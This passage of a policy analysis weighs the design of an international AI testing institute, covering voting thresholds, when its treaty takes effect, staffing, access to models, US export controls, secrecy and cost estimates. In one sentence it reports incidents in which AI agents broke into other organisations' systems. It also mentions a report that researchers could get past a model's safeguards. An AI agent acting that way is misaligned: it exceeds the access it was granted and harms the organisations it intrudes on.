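Abstentions can further lower the number of votes needed for a decision. In most international organisations, a member that abstains does not count as voting. If 26 of the 38 members attended and eight abstained, 18 would vote and 12 could decide, which is less than a third of the membership. Anyone assessing the organisation should check that the Council's rules of procedure specify how it treats abstentions.

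Thirteen of the 38 members can stop a decision in two ways. If all 38 attend and vote, 13 votes against are enough to defeat it. If 13 stay away, the remaining 25 are too few for a quorum. Staying away also blocks everything else on the agenda, so a minority that did it often would paralyse the organisation.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, Magliveras wrote, two would form a quorum and one vote could be enough to pass a decision. This is true only if the other member present abstains. If that member votes against, the decision fails with 50% of the vote.

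His larger concern about starting with three members is sound, though a different calculation supports it better. If all three attend and vote, two votes are exactly two thirds, so two states could outvote the third on everything once they had tried for consensus. The first members will also make unusually important decisions, such as adopting rules of procedure, approving new members and agreeing a scale of assessment. States that ratify later will have to accept those decisions or find the votes to change them.

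This may soon happen. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reported that the Russian government accepted it in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China. Once Russia gives notice, one more ratification would bring the agreement into force. If no one else joined quickly, China and Russia would have two of the three votes.

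A member can leave simply by giving at least a year's written notice, though it still owes whatever it had agreed to pay. The organisation will be harder for any two members to control as more join, but Magliveras warns that its future would be in doubt if membership did not grow.

Drafters can fix the voting rule in a few words by requiring approval from a share of all members, whether or not they attend. If the agreement had required votes from half of all members as well as two thirds of those voting, at least 19 of the 38 would have had to agree.

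### When the treaty takes effect

Three ratifications is a very low bar, which is attractive because the agreement can take effect quickly. At the other extreme, the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty required ratification by 44 named states, all with nuclear reactors of some kind. The United States and China signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after the negotiations, each missing state can still prevent the treaty from taking effect, even though most of the world has joined it.

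Requiring named states to ratify before a treaty takes effect can be sensible when the treaty would be worthless without them, as a limit on training frontier AI models would be without the United States and China. It is a mistake to name 44 states when fewer would do, or to let one state's refusal block the treaty indefinitely. A treaty could allow the states that have ratified to bring it into force among themselves after five years.

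The plan for the Advisory Centre takes a third approach, in which the statute's start depends on funding as well as the number of members. Members would cover the Centre's cost of about $4.5 million a year according to the UN's own scale, up to a limit. The poorest countries would each pay at most 1% of the budget, and the countries with the highest UN rates at most 10%. The statute would take effect after 20 countries had ratified it, including at least five of the least developed, and only if the members' limits added up to at least 100% of the budget. These were recommendations to the trade law commission's session in June and July 2026.

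Even with 20 members, the Centre could fail the money test. If the members were five of the least developed countries and 15 countries with a limit of 5%, such as Kenya, Peru or Vietnam, their limits would add up to only 80%, and the Centre could not open. If four of the 15 were instead countries with a limit of 10%, such as Canada or Germany, the total would be exactly 100%, and the Centre could open.

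Some participants wanted a lower number, such as ten, to get the Centre started sooner, but most preferred 20 as a sign of political support. The meeting also excluded voluntary contributions from the total because they are too unstable for planning a budget. The UN office that would receive the ratifications normally counts documents and does not add up percentages, so an interim secretariat would have to help. A treaty with a funding threshold should therefore specify who calculates the total.

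### Voting in the example institute

If the example institute's founders weight votes by income, even a 70% threshold would let four of the twelve members make every decision without the others. The largest member would have 25% of the votes and the next three would have 15% each, which adds up to exactly 70%.

The eight small members together have only 30% of the votes, too few to block a decision. The largest member could block one with the support of any two of them, so each small member would be useful to it as an ally.

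If a decision also needed the support of seven of the 12 members, the four largest would have to persuade at least three of the smaller ones, and any six small members could block it. The EU's governments use a similar double test for many decisions, which need the support of at least 55% of members representing at least 65% of the population.

| Rule (illustration; all members vote) | Can the four largest decide alone? | Can the eight smallest decide alone? | Smallest number of members that can block |
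|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No | No | 1 |
| One vote each, two thirds to decide | No | Yes | 5 |
| Votes by income, 70% to decide | Yes | No | 2 |
| Votes by income, 70% to decide, plus seven members | No | No | 2 |

Finance ministries would probably be least willing to accept the second rule in the table, because the eight smallest members could set a budget and leave the other four to pay most of it. Copying the Chinese-led organisation's quorum rule would make this worse. A quorum would be eight members and a decision would need six of their votes, so if only the eight smallest attended, six members with 22.5% of the income could decide.

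The double test is the best of the four for the example institute. Its weakness is that two members can block a decision (see the blocking column), because the largest member and any one of the next three together have 40% of the income. If those two governments disagreed with the rest, the budget could stall.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, had a rule for breaking such a deadlock. Under its interim agreements, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes for an important decision, which required some European support. After 60 days without agreement, the extra share dropped to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without European support. The example institute could use a milder rule, under which the previous year's budget would continue if the council had not agreed a new one within 60 days. Members could still argue about an increase, but nobody could close the institute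 by refusing to vote.

Adding a function should be harder than passing a budget, because governments will have joined on the promise of a narrow mandate. The founders could require the agreement of three quarters of the members, or nine of the 12, who together provide at least three quarters of the income. If only the largest member objected, the other 11 would have exactly 75% of the income and could go ahead. Any income threshold above 75% would give the largest member a veto, so drafters should set one only if they intend that. The United States has a similar veto at the International Monetary Fund, where the most important changes need 85% of the votes.

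The same double test can decide when the treaty takes effect, by requiring ratification from at least seven members that together provide at least 70% of the expected income. If any seven ratifications were enough, seven of the smallest members could found an institute with 26.25% of that income. Requiring the four largest members to ratify would let a lost election in any one of them stop the treaty. Under the double test, the institute could still open without the largest member, but ten of the other 11 would have to ratify.

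The last check is to add or remove a member and recalculate the weights, because they change whenever the membership does. If a thirteenth state joined with the same income as one of the eight small members, the share of the four largest would fall from 70% to about 67.5%. Under the simple income rule, those four would then need another member's support, even though nobody had voted to change the rules.

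If the largest member left, the next three would have 20% each and the other eight 5% each. Any two of those three could then block a decision, which they could not do before. A fixed requirement for seven members would also become stricter, since it would mean seven of 11 instead of seven of 12. The treaty should instead require more than half of the current members, which is seven of 12 at the start and six of 11 after a departure.

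## Check that the body could get the staff, access and security it needs

A founding treaty allows a body to hire people and sign contracts, but good testers must also want the jobs, and developers must give it access to their models. An assessor can estimate staffing with simple arithmetic. Access is harder to judge because it depends on companies and their home governments.

### How many people the work needs

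The amount of testing should determine the size of the staff. Suppose the example institute runs 24 full tests a year, nearly five for each of five leading developers, and 40 short tests of lesser models and updates. A technical employee works about 40 weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training, and spends a tenth of that time on administration.

| Step (illustration) | Calculation | Result |
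|---|---|---|
| Full tests | 24 tests × 10 people × 8 weeks | 1,920 person-weeks |
| Short tests | 40 tests × 3 people × 2 weeks | 240 person-weeks |
| Working time per person | 40 weeks less 10% | 36 weeks |
| Time kept for research | One third of 36 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Time left for testing | 36 − 12 | 24 weeks |
| Technical staff | 2,160 ÷ 24 | 90 people |

Spending a third of the time on research is reasonable because tests become less useful as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. It was the British institute's hardest such test to date, and both OpenAI models solved it. An institute that stopped building new tests would soon have none that could distinguish one leading model from another.

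The example institute also needs 25 people in security and computing. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes six employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works an average of about 29 over the year. Another nine run the computers, six handle vetting and secure rooms, and four control access to data and investigate incidents. The 35 administrators bring the total staff to 150. They are eight lawyers and access negotiators, seven people who deal with member governments, five who publish and translate, and 15 in personnel, finance and buildings, or one for every ten employees.

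If model releases doubled, testing would take 4,320 person-weeks, but research could stay at 1,080. Dividing the total of 5,400 person-weeks by 36 gives 150 technical staff. The computing team would double to 18, and personnel and finance would grow to 23. In this illustration, the whole institute would need 227 people, about 50% more than before.

The council might refuse to pay for more staff. Even if the example institute cancelled all its research, its existing 90 technical staff would have only three quarters of the time needed for testing. France's national evaluation institute, in a paper that AISI summarises, advises testers with limited resources to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, and to begin with light tests. With those 90 staff, the example institute could give all 128 models a short test and still have time for 17 full tests.

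These are annual averages, and models do not arrive evenly through the year. A developer is unlikely to wait eight weeks for a report. If it allows four, the same full test needs 20 people at once, and three such models arriving together would occupy 60 of the 90. Adding people would not speed up some tests. Before settling the number of posts, the founders should therefore ask developers how much notice they would give.

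The weakest figures in the calculation are the number of people and weeks needed per test. Existing institutes could supply better figures from their own records. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, so a staff of 90 is at least plausible.

### Whether they would take the jobs

The pay figures below are approximate 2025 figures from the UN's published scale and from job advertisements. An assessor should update them, especially the company figures, because company pay has probably risen.

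| Employer | Pay for a technical specialist | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| UN professional scale, grade P-4, in New York | About $150,000, usually free of income tax | Pension, family allowances, help with school fees |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 before tax (about $85,000–$190,000) | Civil service pension |
| Leading American AI company | Often $300,000–$450,000 before tax | Shares, which can be worth more than the salary |

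No public body can match the companies' pay. But the UN pay scale compares well with AISI's after tax, because a British employee on £145,000 takes home only about £89,000, or $115,000. AISI has still hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some testers will evidently accept much less money for interesting public work. Early access to frontier models is part of what makes the work interesting, so an institute that lost its access could soon lose its best staff.

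The UN scale is a bigger problem for young specialists. Grades depend heavily on years of experience, and P-4 normally requires seven, so a brilliant engineer of 27 might qualify only for P-2, at much lower pay. AISI deals with this by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service salaries. A treaty body could write its own pay scale, while a unit inside the UN would probably have to use the UN's. Lawyers and administrators resent special scales, and finance ministries may fear that other organisations will ask for them too.

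Secondment, in which a government lends an employee and usually keeps paying the salary, is quicker. Seconded staff often already have security clearance. But their careers still depend on their own government, which may expect to hear about findings early and can call them home. If the example institute borrowed half its technical staff in proportion to national income, the largest member would send 11 people and each small member would send one or two, which could be all the technical staff it has.

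Short contracts attract people who would not leave a company for good, but they also create turnover. On three-year contracts, 30 of the 90 technical staff would leave each year. If each replacement took six months to recruit, vet and train, the institute would lose a sixth of its technical capacity. Five-year contracts would reduce the loss to a tenth. Some staff will leave for companies whose models they tested, so the institute needs a waiting period before such moves, though a long one will put applicants off.

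National quotas make parliaments more willing to pay for the body, but they shrink the pool of candidates for each job. Under a strict quota based on income, a small member would get five or six of the 150 posts, and a technical post reserved for its citizens could stay empty for months. A looser rule would restrict hiring less. For example, the institute could cap any one nationality at a quarter of the staff and otherwise appoint technical staff on merit, from outside the membership if necessary.

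### What each level of access can show

Belfield wrote in 2024 that independent testing before release would require structured access to a model and perhaps its weights. The conclusions an evaluator can honestly draw depend on how much access the developer provides.

| Level of access | What an evaluator can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers can do with the model now | What the model could do without its safeguards; whether the developer will change it tomorrow |
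| Pre-release interface | The same, in time to warn governments or the developer | Whether the released version will be the same |
| Pre-release interface with safeguards off | How capable the underlying model is | How well the safeguards work in public use |
| Internal documents | How the developer trained and tested the model, and whether its safety claims match its records | Anything the developer did not record or hand over |
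| Weights | How the model works inside, and how its abilities change with further training | How the developer uses it internally |

The levels of access do not form a strict ranking. Documents can show that a model saw the test questions during training, which an evaluator with only the weights might never discover. AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards disabled and warns that the results do not describe the models in public use. A government worried about a stolen model needs that test, but to assess the risk from ordinary criminals it also needs one with the safeguards on.

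If testers find a dangerous ability through the public interface, the ability is real, but if they find nothing, the model may be safe or they may have needed more access. Each of the institute's reports should therefore state the level of access beside the result. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so the institute may be able to say more about a Chinese model than about one from a cooperative company in California that keeps its weights private.

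### What outside testers get in 2026

Britain's access is voluntary, so its AI Security Institute cannot compel developers to submit models. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute expertise, not impose requirements on developers. The Zero Energy tests show how far willing developers will go. But Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so.

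The EU has both arrangements. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained Mythos 5 by negotiation, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA received the model three months after selected partners did, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported.

The AI Office has statutory enforcement powers, which took effect in August. It used them after two incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. The Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that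 lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these cases.

Article 92 of the Act goes beyond documents. It lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, request access through an interface or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If some of the example institute's members belong to the EU, the founders should ask whether the Commission would appoint the institute's staff as experts. This is probably the closest a body without inspection powers could get to compulsory access. However, the Act applies to models on the European market, so a company that first offers a model only to American customers may be out of reach just when early testing matters.

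Members could also pass their own laws. Stanciuc reported that the September call for controls on frontier AI included mandatory testing. A national law could require this testing and accept a report from the institute as proof that a developer had complied. As with trade rules, this works only if developers value the members' markets enough to stay in them.

### How a home government can withhold a model

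The American framework for early access rests on the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. A foreign institute would therefore normally have to wait for the American review, and would also have to be one of the chosen partners.

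The order rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the company had already given the government a preview. This was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's statement, which MLex (2026) published, the government had learned of a report that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

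Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by citizenship, and the controls also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a vetted group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. An institute halfway through an eight-week test would have lost 18 days, about a third of its time.

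The US government can also limit access to models by asking developers to restrict it. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies". The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

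The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a think tank critical of the president, but its point about incentives is persuasive. The order's promise not to create a licensing system would do little to reassure a foreign tester if companies treated each request as an instruction.

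The October reversal is encouraging for Britain, but it doesn't give any other country a right to access. The administration finalised its framework in August without publishing it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unanswered whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain lost access to a model for a time despite being a close ally with a respected institute and three years of experience, so twelve middle powers should expect interruptions at least as often.

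Losing early access would hardly change the example institute's staffing, since its testers could examine the same models after release. But their work would be less useful, because any warning would come when the public already had the model. To prepare, the founders can have each access agreement require the developer to tell the institute promptly, if the law allows, when a government blocks sharing, and to provide the model within a fixed number of days after the block ends.

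### What the joint testing exercises achieved

Even if developers cooperate, the members have to work together and share their findings. The network of national institutes has tried working together in three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1, which required no special access because Meta had published its weights.

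Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Security Institute names participants from every network member except the United States.

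The exercises show that nine institutes with different languages and budgets can divide up a test and publish a common result. They are much weaker evidence that governments would share a dangerous finding about an unreleased model, because the exercises were meant to improve methods and no government was asked to share such a finding.

### Why members may keep findings to themselves

A member might have good reasons to hold back a finding. The finding could help an attacker, or the developer might have supplied the model under a promise of secrecy. If the information came from a foreign intelligence service, the usual rule forbids passing it on without that service's consent. A member's spies may also prefer to use a newly found software weakness before anyone repairs it. The American benchmark of models' hacking ability is classified, so an ally that has seen it probably could not explain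 to eleven partners why a model had crossed the threshold.

Even a small risk of leaks from each government adds up across 12 members. For example, if each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 11% a year and 45% over five years. With only the four largest members, it would be 4% a year. Small members will object to being left out, but a developer will make the same calculation when deciding whether to give the body access.

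A classified annex lets the institute publish its main conclusions and send the sensitive details only to cleared officials. Canada's institute recommends something similar, according to AISI. Evaluators would be as open as possible about their aims and methods but would withhold information such as test data on cyberattacks and on chemical or biological weapons. Members need a common security agreement before they can use annexes, since governments classify and store documents differently. Some small members may have no cleared official who can understand the contents. The annex could also be used to hide embarrassing results, so the board of experts should decide what goes there, based only on whether the information would help an attacker.

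If a country runs a test on its own premises, the model and the raw data stay there and only the results go to the institute. The other members then have to trust that country, which will be easier if two testers from other members attend and the institute keeps a sealed record. Testing this way would not get round American export controls, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter lifting the June controls specifically mentioned deemed exports. A team from 12 countries could therefore be barred from a test in San Francisco as easily as from one at the institute.

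Immunity keeps the institute's files out of members' courts, but it does not protect the files from hackers or dishonest employees, and it could shield an employee who sold a developer's secrets. The treaty should require the head of the institute to waive immunity when there is good evidence of a deliberate leak, so that a national court can try the case.

The institute also has to decide which secrets to hold. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND for the security of model weights. In 2024 no AI company reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Stopping a hostile state requires even stronger security. An institute with 25 security and computing staff should not expect to do better than the developers. It should decline to store unreleased weights, even if a company offers them, and examine those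 models on the developer's own machines.

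## Estimate what the body would cost

The example institute has 150 posts, secure rooms and a yearly programme of tests, which is enough detail for an assessor to price it. The safest way is to estimate the cost twice from different evidence. One estimate uses what similar bodies spend, and the other adds up the prices of everything the new body would buy. If the two totals are far apart, either the list of purchases has a gap or the similar bodies do different work, and it is worth finding out which.

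### Curl's six ranges

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations, which ranged from about $10 million a year for the IPCC to $3 billion for the International Space Station. It groups the organisations by function and estimates what an AI body with each function might cost.

| Function | Yearly cost | What could change it for AI |
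|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Frequent reports may require paid experts |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | Countries can fund national institutes of very different sizes instead |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | The number of companies to check |
| Crisis response | $100 million–$1 billion | Existing bodies, such as the World Health Organization, could do part of the work |
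| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Studying risks needs less computing power than training frontier models |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Subsidised access is cheap, but internet connections are not |

The top of each range is ten times the bottom, which is too wide for setting a budget but can help identify proposals whose costs are off by a factor of ten or more. The ranges are also one person's judgement, and later proposals do not always fit them. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a proposed Global Fund for AI with an initial target of $1–3 billion to help countries build basic skills and computing capacity over two to four years. That is between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, and most of that span is below Curl's range for sharing benefits.

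Curl has no separate category for testing. It lists the national institutes under political coordination, so the example institute would cost between $50 million and $500 million.

### Newer figures for the main comparators

Curl's budgets date from 2024 or earlier. The figures below are for 2025, and all except the IPCC's are approximate. The assumed exchange rates are $1.15 to the euro, $1.30 to the pound and $1.20 to the Swiss franc.

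| Body | Yearly figure | In dollars | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | CHF 6.9 million | $8 million | Meetings, travel and a small secretariat; the scientists are unpaid |
| OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate | €85 million | $100 million | Inspections, laboratories and about 500 staff |
| IAEA | €430 million | $500 million | Its regular work; voluntary contributions are extra |
| CERN | CHF 1.3 billion | $1.6 billion | Accelerators and about 2,700 employed staff |
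| AISI, the UK institute | £66 million | $86 million | Testing, research and grants |
| US institute | $10 million | $10 million | Testing and standards |
| Canadian institute | C$10 million | $7 million | A fifth of a five-year grant of C$50 million |

Curl gave the British institute's budget as £100 million, but that was the government's initial funding. Using it as a yearly figure would overstate the 2025 budget by about half. This mistake is easy to make because governments often announce the total for several years.

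Dividing a budget by the number of staff makes bodies of different sizes easier to compare. The IAEA and the OPCW each spend a little under $200,000 per employee, which would come to $29 million a year for the example institute's 150 staff. CERN spends nearly $580,000 per employee, which would come to $87 million. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, so its total spending was at most about $860,000 per technical employee. At that rate, the example institute, with 90 technical staff, would cost up to $77 million, including its other staff.

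AISI is the best match because it does the same work. The two inspectorates need far less computing power, and CERN has to run accelerators. The first pass therefore gives an upper figure of about $77 million, which still needs adjustment.

### Adjusting a comparator's budget

The first adjustment is for scope. AISI gives research grants, which the example institute would not do, but AISI does not have to run a council of 12 governments or translate its reports for them. AISI has also had priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, so its budget may understate the cost of its computing.

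Choices about meetings and translation can substantially change a budget. In March 2026 the IPCC (2026) projected its 2027 spending under three plans. It would spend CHF 9.8 million if it met in person and translated its reports in full, CHF 7.1 million if it held most meetings online and translated only the summaries, and CHF 3.1 million, less than a third of the first figure, if it held no in-person meetings and translated nothing. Most of the money helps people from developing countries and former communist economies attend meetings, so the savings would come largely from their travel.

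The estimate also has to account for pay. The IPCC is cheap because researchers volunteer hundreds of hours each, as Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports. Curl doubts that an AI panel could rely on volunteers as much, because AI changes faster and the panel would have to report more often. The UN's AI panel has to report every year, while an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

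It is better to allow for this by pricing the members' extra time directly than by multiplying the IPCC's yearly spending by six or seven. Multiplying would give $50–58 million, which is too much because the AI panel's reports are much shorter and go through fewer rounds of review. Yoshua Bengio, one of the AI panel's two chairs, said that most members had two or three meetings a week before their first report, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Suppose each of the 40 members gives one day a week, so that together they do the work of eight full-time experts. At the UN's price of $219,800 a year for a mid-career specialist in Geneva, their time is worth about $1.8 million a year, none of which would appear in a budget.

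Inflation is the simplest adjustment. At 3% a year, a budget of $10 million in 2024 is equivalent to $10.6 million in 2026. Exchange rates can matter more. If the dollar loses a tenth of its value against the franc, a member that pays a Swiss body in dollars needs 11% more dollars to cover the same amount in francs.

### What members paid and what the work needed

A budget shows what governments agreed to pay, which may be much less than the work requires. The UN Secretary-General asked for $8.5 million in 2025 to begin carrying out the Pact for the Future, the agreement that led to the AI panel. Member states approved $2.9 million, according to the research institute IISD.

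The request included an office for digital and emerging technologies. The Secretary-General wanted ten new posts for it, plus regular funding for six that donors had been paying for. In *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (United Nations, 2024), the UN's advisory committee on budgets recommended only the six and wanted a clearer account of how the office would avoid duplicating the work of others. That may have been sensible, but an assessor who later compares another body with this office will see the cost of six people and could easily assume that six were enough.

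First-year budgets are especially misleading because they may not cover a full year of staffing. The UN expected the ten new posts to be vacant for half of the first year on average, so it budgeted $2.3 million for all 16 posts in 2025 and $3.1 million in 2026.

In 2025 the IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million but received only CHF 3.8 million, and took the rest from savings. A cost estimate should use spending rather than income, plus the cost of anything the body had to leave out, such as the junior post the IPCC left vacant to save money.

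### How the UN priced a scientific panel

When a draft UN resolution would cost money, the Secretariat publishes a statement of its budget implications. These statements are very useful because they contain real prices. For example, the United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) prices a 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war.

| Item | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
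| Documents in six languages | – | $43,200 | $115,100 |
| Video links for 20 meetings a year | $46,000 | $46,000 | – |
| Webcasts of the same meetings | $5,900 | $5,900 | – |
| The chair's travel for ten days in New York | $9,500 | $9,500 | – |
| Staff assessment | – | $5,200 | $13,800 |
| Total | $61,400 | $109,800 | $128,900 |

Staff assessment is an internal tax on UN salaries, and the UN also counts this tax as income. The 2026 document would have 15,000 words and the final report 40,000. Both would cost $2.88 a word for all six languages, a rate an assessor can use in other estimates.

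The statement's low estimate for the panel, about $300,000 over three years, leaves out the costs of a secretariat, the members' time and bringing the other 20 members to New York. Under the resolution, the panel is also meant to commission studies, but the statement includes no money for them. The Secretariat said that it could not identify any other work to cut in 2025. The General Assembly's budget committee still proposed that the UN make "every effort" to absorb the $61,400, according to the United Nations' *Programme budget implications relating to the programme budget for 2025* (2024).

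The AI panel seems to have no such statement. The United Nations was to support the panel within existing resources, so in principle there was no new cost to state. But those resources are shrinking. A revised United Nations proposal for 2026 reduced overall resources by 15.1% and posts by 18.8%.

An assessor can make a rough estimate for the AI panel from UN prices.

| Item (illustration) | Calculation | Yearly cost |
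|---|---|---|
| Annual report in six languages | 40,000 words × $2.88 | $115,000 |
| Weekly meetings by video | 46 × $2,300 | $106,000 |
| One retreat in person | 40 trips × $3,270 | $131,000 |
| Secretariat | 5 specialists × $219,800 | $1,099,000 |
| Total | | $1,451,000 |

The price of a trip comes from another UN working group, whose 48 trips cost $156,900. Adding $1.8 million for the members' time would bring the total to about $3.2 million, which is below Curl's range for scientific consensus. The list leaves out commissioned research, outside reviewers and a second retreat, which together could easily bring the panel's cost to $5 million. Bengio found the first retreat, in Madrid, very productive and asked governments to pay for more.

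### Pricing the example institute

The example institute's largest expense is full staff cost, which means salary plus pension, allowances, recruitment, office space and support for each post. The UN's figure of $219,800 for a specialist in Geneva excludes office space and support, for which $30,000 is a reasonable estimate. A technical allowance of another $30,000 would help the institute compete for testers, bringing the cost of each technical post to about $280,000. A British tester at the top of AISI's pay range would cost nearly the same, including pension and office space.

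The 25 security and computing staff cost $230,000 each and the 35 administrators $190,000. The whole staff therefore costs $37.6 million.

Computing is harder to price. The institute has to run models whose weights are public, retrain some of them to see how easily their safeguards can be removed, and develop new tests. If it rents 400 AI chips at $3 an hour each for all 8,760 hours of the year, it will spend about $10.5 million. For comparison, Curl reports that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that builds its own models, spends $30 million a year on computing.

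Model access is the cost of using closed models through their developers' interfaces. The institute's 24 full tests cost $150,000 each and its 40 short tests cost $10,000 each, for a total of $4 million. Some developers may give free access for testing, but the institute should be able to pay if they stop.

Secure premises cost $3 million a year more than ordinary offices, mainly for guards, alarms and separate computer networks. Travel comes to $1.65 million for 500 trips at about $3,300 each. If the institute published 480,000 words a year in six languages, translation at the UN's price would add nearly $1.4 million. Outside specialists, audit and insurance cost another $3 million.

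Contingency is money for costs that are likely but that nobody has identified yet. Here it is 15% of everything else.

| Item, in $ million a year (illustration) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31.1 | 37.6 | 50.7 |
| Computing | 3.5 | 10.5 | 35.0 |
| Model access | 1.4 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Secure premises | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Travel and translation | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Outside specialists, audit and insurance | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
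| Contingency, 15% | 6.1 | 9.2 | 17.4 |
| Total | 46.9 | 70.3 | 133.5 |

The formula for the yearly cost is:

(staff + computing + model access + premises + travel and translation + outside services) × 1.15

In the low case, a technical post costs $230,000 and the institute rents 200 chips at $2 an hour. In the high case, the post costs $400,000, because the institute has to compete harder with the companies, and it rents 1,000 chips at $4. Model use for a full test costs $50,000 in the low case and $500,000 in the high case.

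The body would also have one-time start-up costs. Secure rooms and networks might cost $12 million to build. A planning team of 12 working for 18 months would cost $4.5 million. The UN allowed roughly $14,000–16,000 a post for altering offices in New York, and at that rate 150 posts would need about $2.3 million. With a 15% contingency, the total is about $22 million.

### Which input matters most

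Staff is the largest cost, but the assessor knows much more about salaries than about computing. If every price rose by 10%, staff would add about $4.3 million to the total after contingency, while computing would add only $1.2 million. However, moving computing from its low to its high figure, with everything else at its central value, changes the total by $36 million, compared with $23 million for staff. More research into computing needs would therefore narrow the estimate more than another study of pay scales. The best evidence would be existing institutes' computing bills for a few complete tests.

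The number of models to test affects the cost even more, but the council can partly control it by capping the number of full tests. If the number of models doubled, the institute would need 227 people, by the earlier staffing calculation. If spending on computing, model access, travel and translation also doubled, the yearly cost would rise from $70 million to about $114 million.

The low and high totals are also too far apart to be likely, because every item would have to go well or badly together to reach them. If the errors are independent, some will cancel. The usual way to allow for this is to take the difference between each item's high and central figures, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. That gives $30 million, or $34 million with contingency, so a more likely high total is $104 million. The same method gives a low total of about $59 million. However,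 a chip shortage would raise the price of both computing and model access, so those two errors are not independent, and the high total should be somewhat above $104 million.

### Comparing the two passes

The first pass gave up to $77 million and the second gives $70 million, which is close enough to suggest that the list has no large gap. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the pay figures in the second pass are close to AISI's and salaries make up more than half of the total. For a more independent check, an assessor could ask another institute, perhaps Japan's or Singapore's, what a test costs it from start to finish.

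If the second estimate had come to $30 million, close to the figure from the inspectorates, the first thing to check would have been whether it left out computing costs. A total of $200 million would have suggested that the plan included training models as well as testing them.

### Allowing for optimism

AACE International, the professional association for cost engineers, sorts estimates into five classes by how much of the design exists. A class 5 estimate is for an idea with at most 2% of the design done, and the true cost could be anywhere from half the estimate to twice as much. Class 3, which organisations often use to approve a budget, needs 10–40% of the design, and the true cost should be no more than 20% below the estimate or 30% above it. In class 1, with most of the design complete, the limits are 10% below and 15% above. AACE wrote these ranges for plants such as refineries,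 so they are only a rough guide for a research institute. The example institute's $70 million estimate is class 5, so the true cost could be anywhere from $35 million to $140 million.

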